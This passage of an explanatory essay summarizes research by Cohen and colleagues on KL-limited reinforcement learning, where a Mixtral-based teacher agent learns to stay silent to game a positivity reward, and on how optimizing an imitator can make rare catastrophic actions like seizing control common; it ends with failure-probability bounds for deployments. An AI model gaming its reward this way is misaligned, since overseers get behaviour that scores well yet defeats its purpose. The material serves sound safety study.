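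More data helps very little, because the rewarded behaviour requires only a simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that as data accumulate, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model. One copy played a student, while the agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from the original Mixtral by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, apparently a better score than conversation usually earned. The first few silences used up much of the permitted divergence. Later ones added little, because the original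 Mixtral also assigned a high probability to silence once the pattern was established.

This also means that a small divergence per word is not reassuring. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations but kept the total allowed divergence the same, the 20-nat agent was silent for a larger share of the time. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

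Cohen and colleagues argue that even the 10-nat agent was probably more than 10 nats away from real human conversation, since it is hard to believe that one teacher in 22,000 behaves this way. But that agent only partly succeeded in staying silent. The divergence is an average over the agent's conversations, so if an agent falls silent in half of them, silence would have to occur in fewer than one human conversation in two billion before we could conclude from silence alone that the divergence exceeds 10 nats.

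The silent teacher is harmless, and the experiment didn't test the theoretical argument's assumption that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple. The experiment does show an agent using a modest allowance to turn a rare pattern in its imitator into the agent's normal behaviour.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a sufficiently good imitator of humans would very probably not wipe out humanity if people only sampled from it. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, so an imitator that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. An action that the imitator takes once in a billion times stays that rare under plain sampling, but optimizing on top of the imitator can select for that action and make it more common.

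As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, based on *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. For example, if three models give one action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and another action 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the imitator uses 0 and 0.8. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a person for help.

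If the true model of the human is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the human, and actions that the human never takes remain impossible. But if the human takes an action once in a billion times, the earlier calculation still applies, and a policy within 10 nats can take it about half the time. Nobody yet knows how to efficiently build even an approximate version of this imitator for a large language model.

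### When the calculation works

A developer can combine these limits if the deployment is narrow enough. Suppose a model has passed ten billion independent tests without a failure, so its failure rate is at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence. In real use, no input is more than 10 times as probable as in the tests, the system releases the best of four answers, and people will use it a million times. The chance of any failure is then at most

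3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10 × 4 × 1,000,000 = 1.2%.

The calculation doesn't require the failures to be independent, because the probability that at least one happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Over a trillion uses, however, the same product is 12,000, which is above 1 and so puts no limit on the probability of a failure.

Each number depends on the deployment as much as on the model. A system that reads printed forms in one office might have a known distribution of inputs, a fixed number of candidate answers and a planned date for retesting. A public chatbot has users who search for inputs that make it fail, so its developer can't justify the factor of 10.

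An agent's actions also change the situations it meets later, so its developer would need a limit on how much more probable any whole history can be in use than in testing. If each step could make a dangerous continuation 10% more probable than in testing, 100 steps could make the whole sequence nearly 14,000 times as probable.
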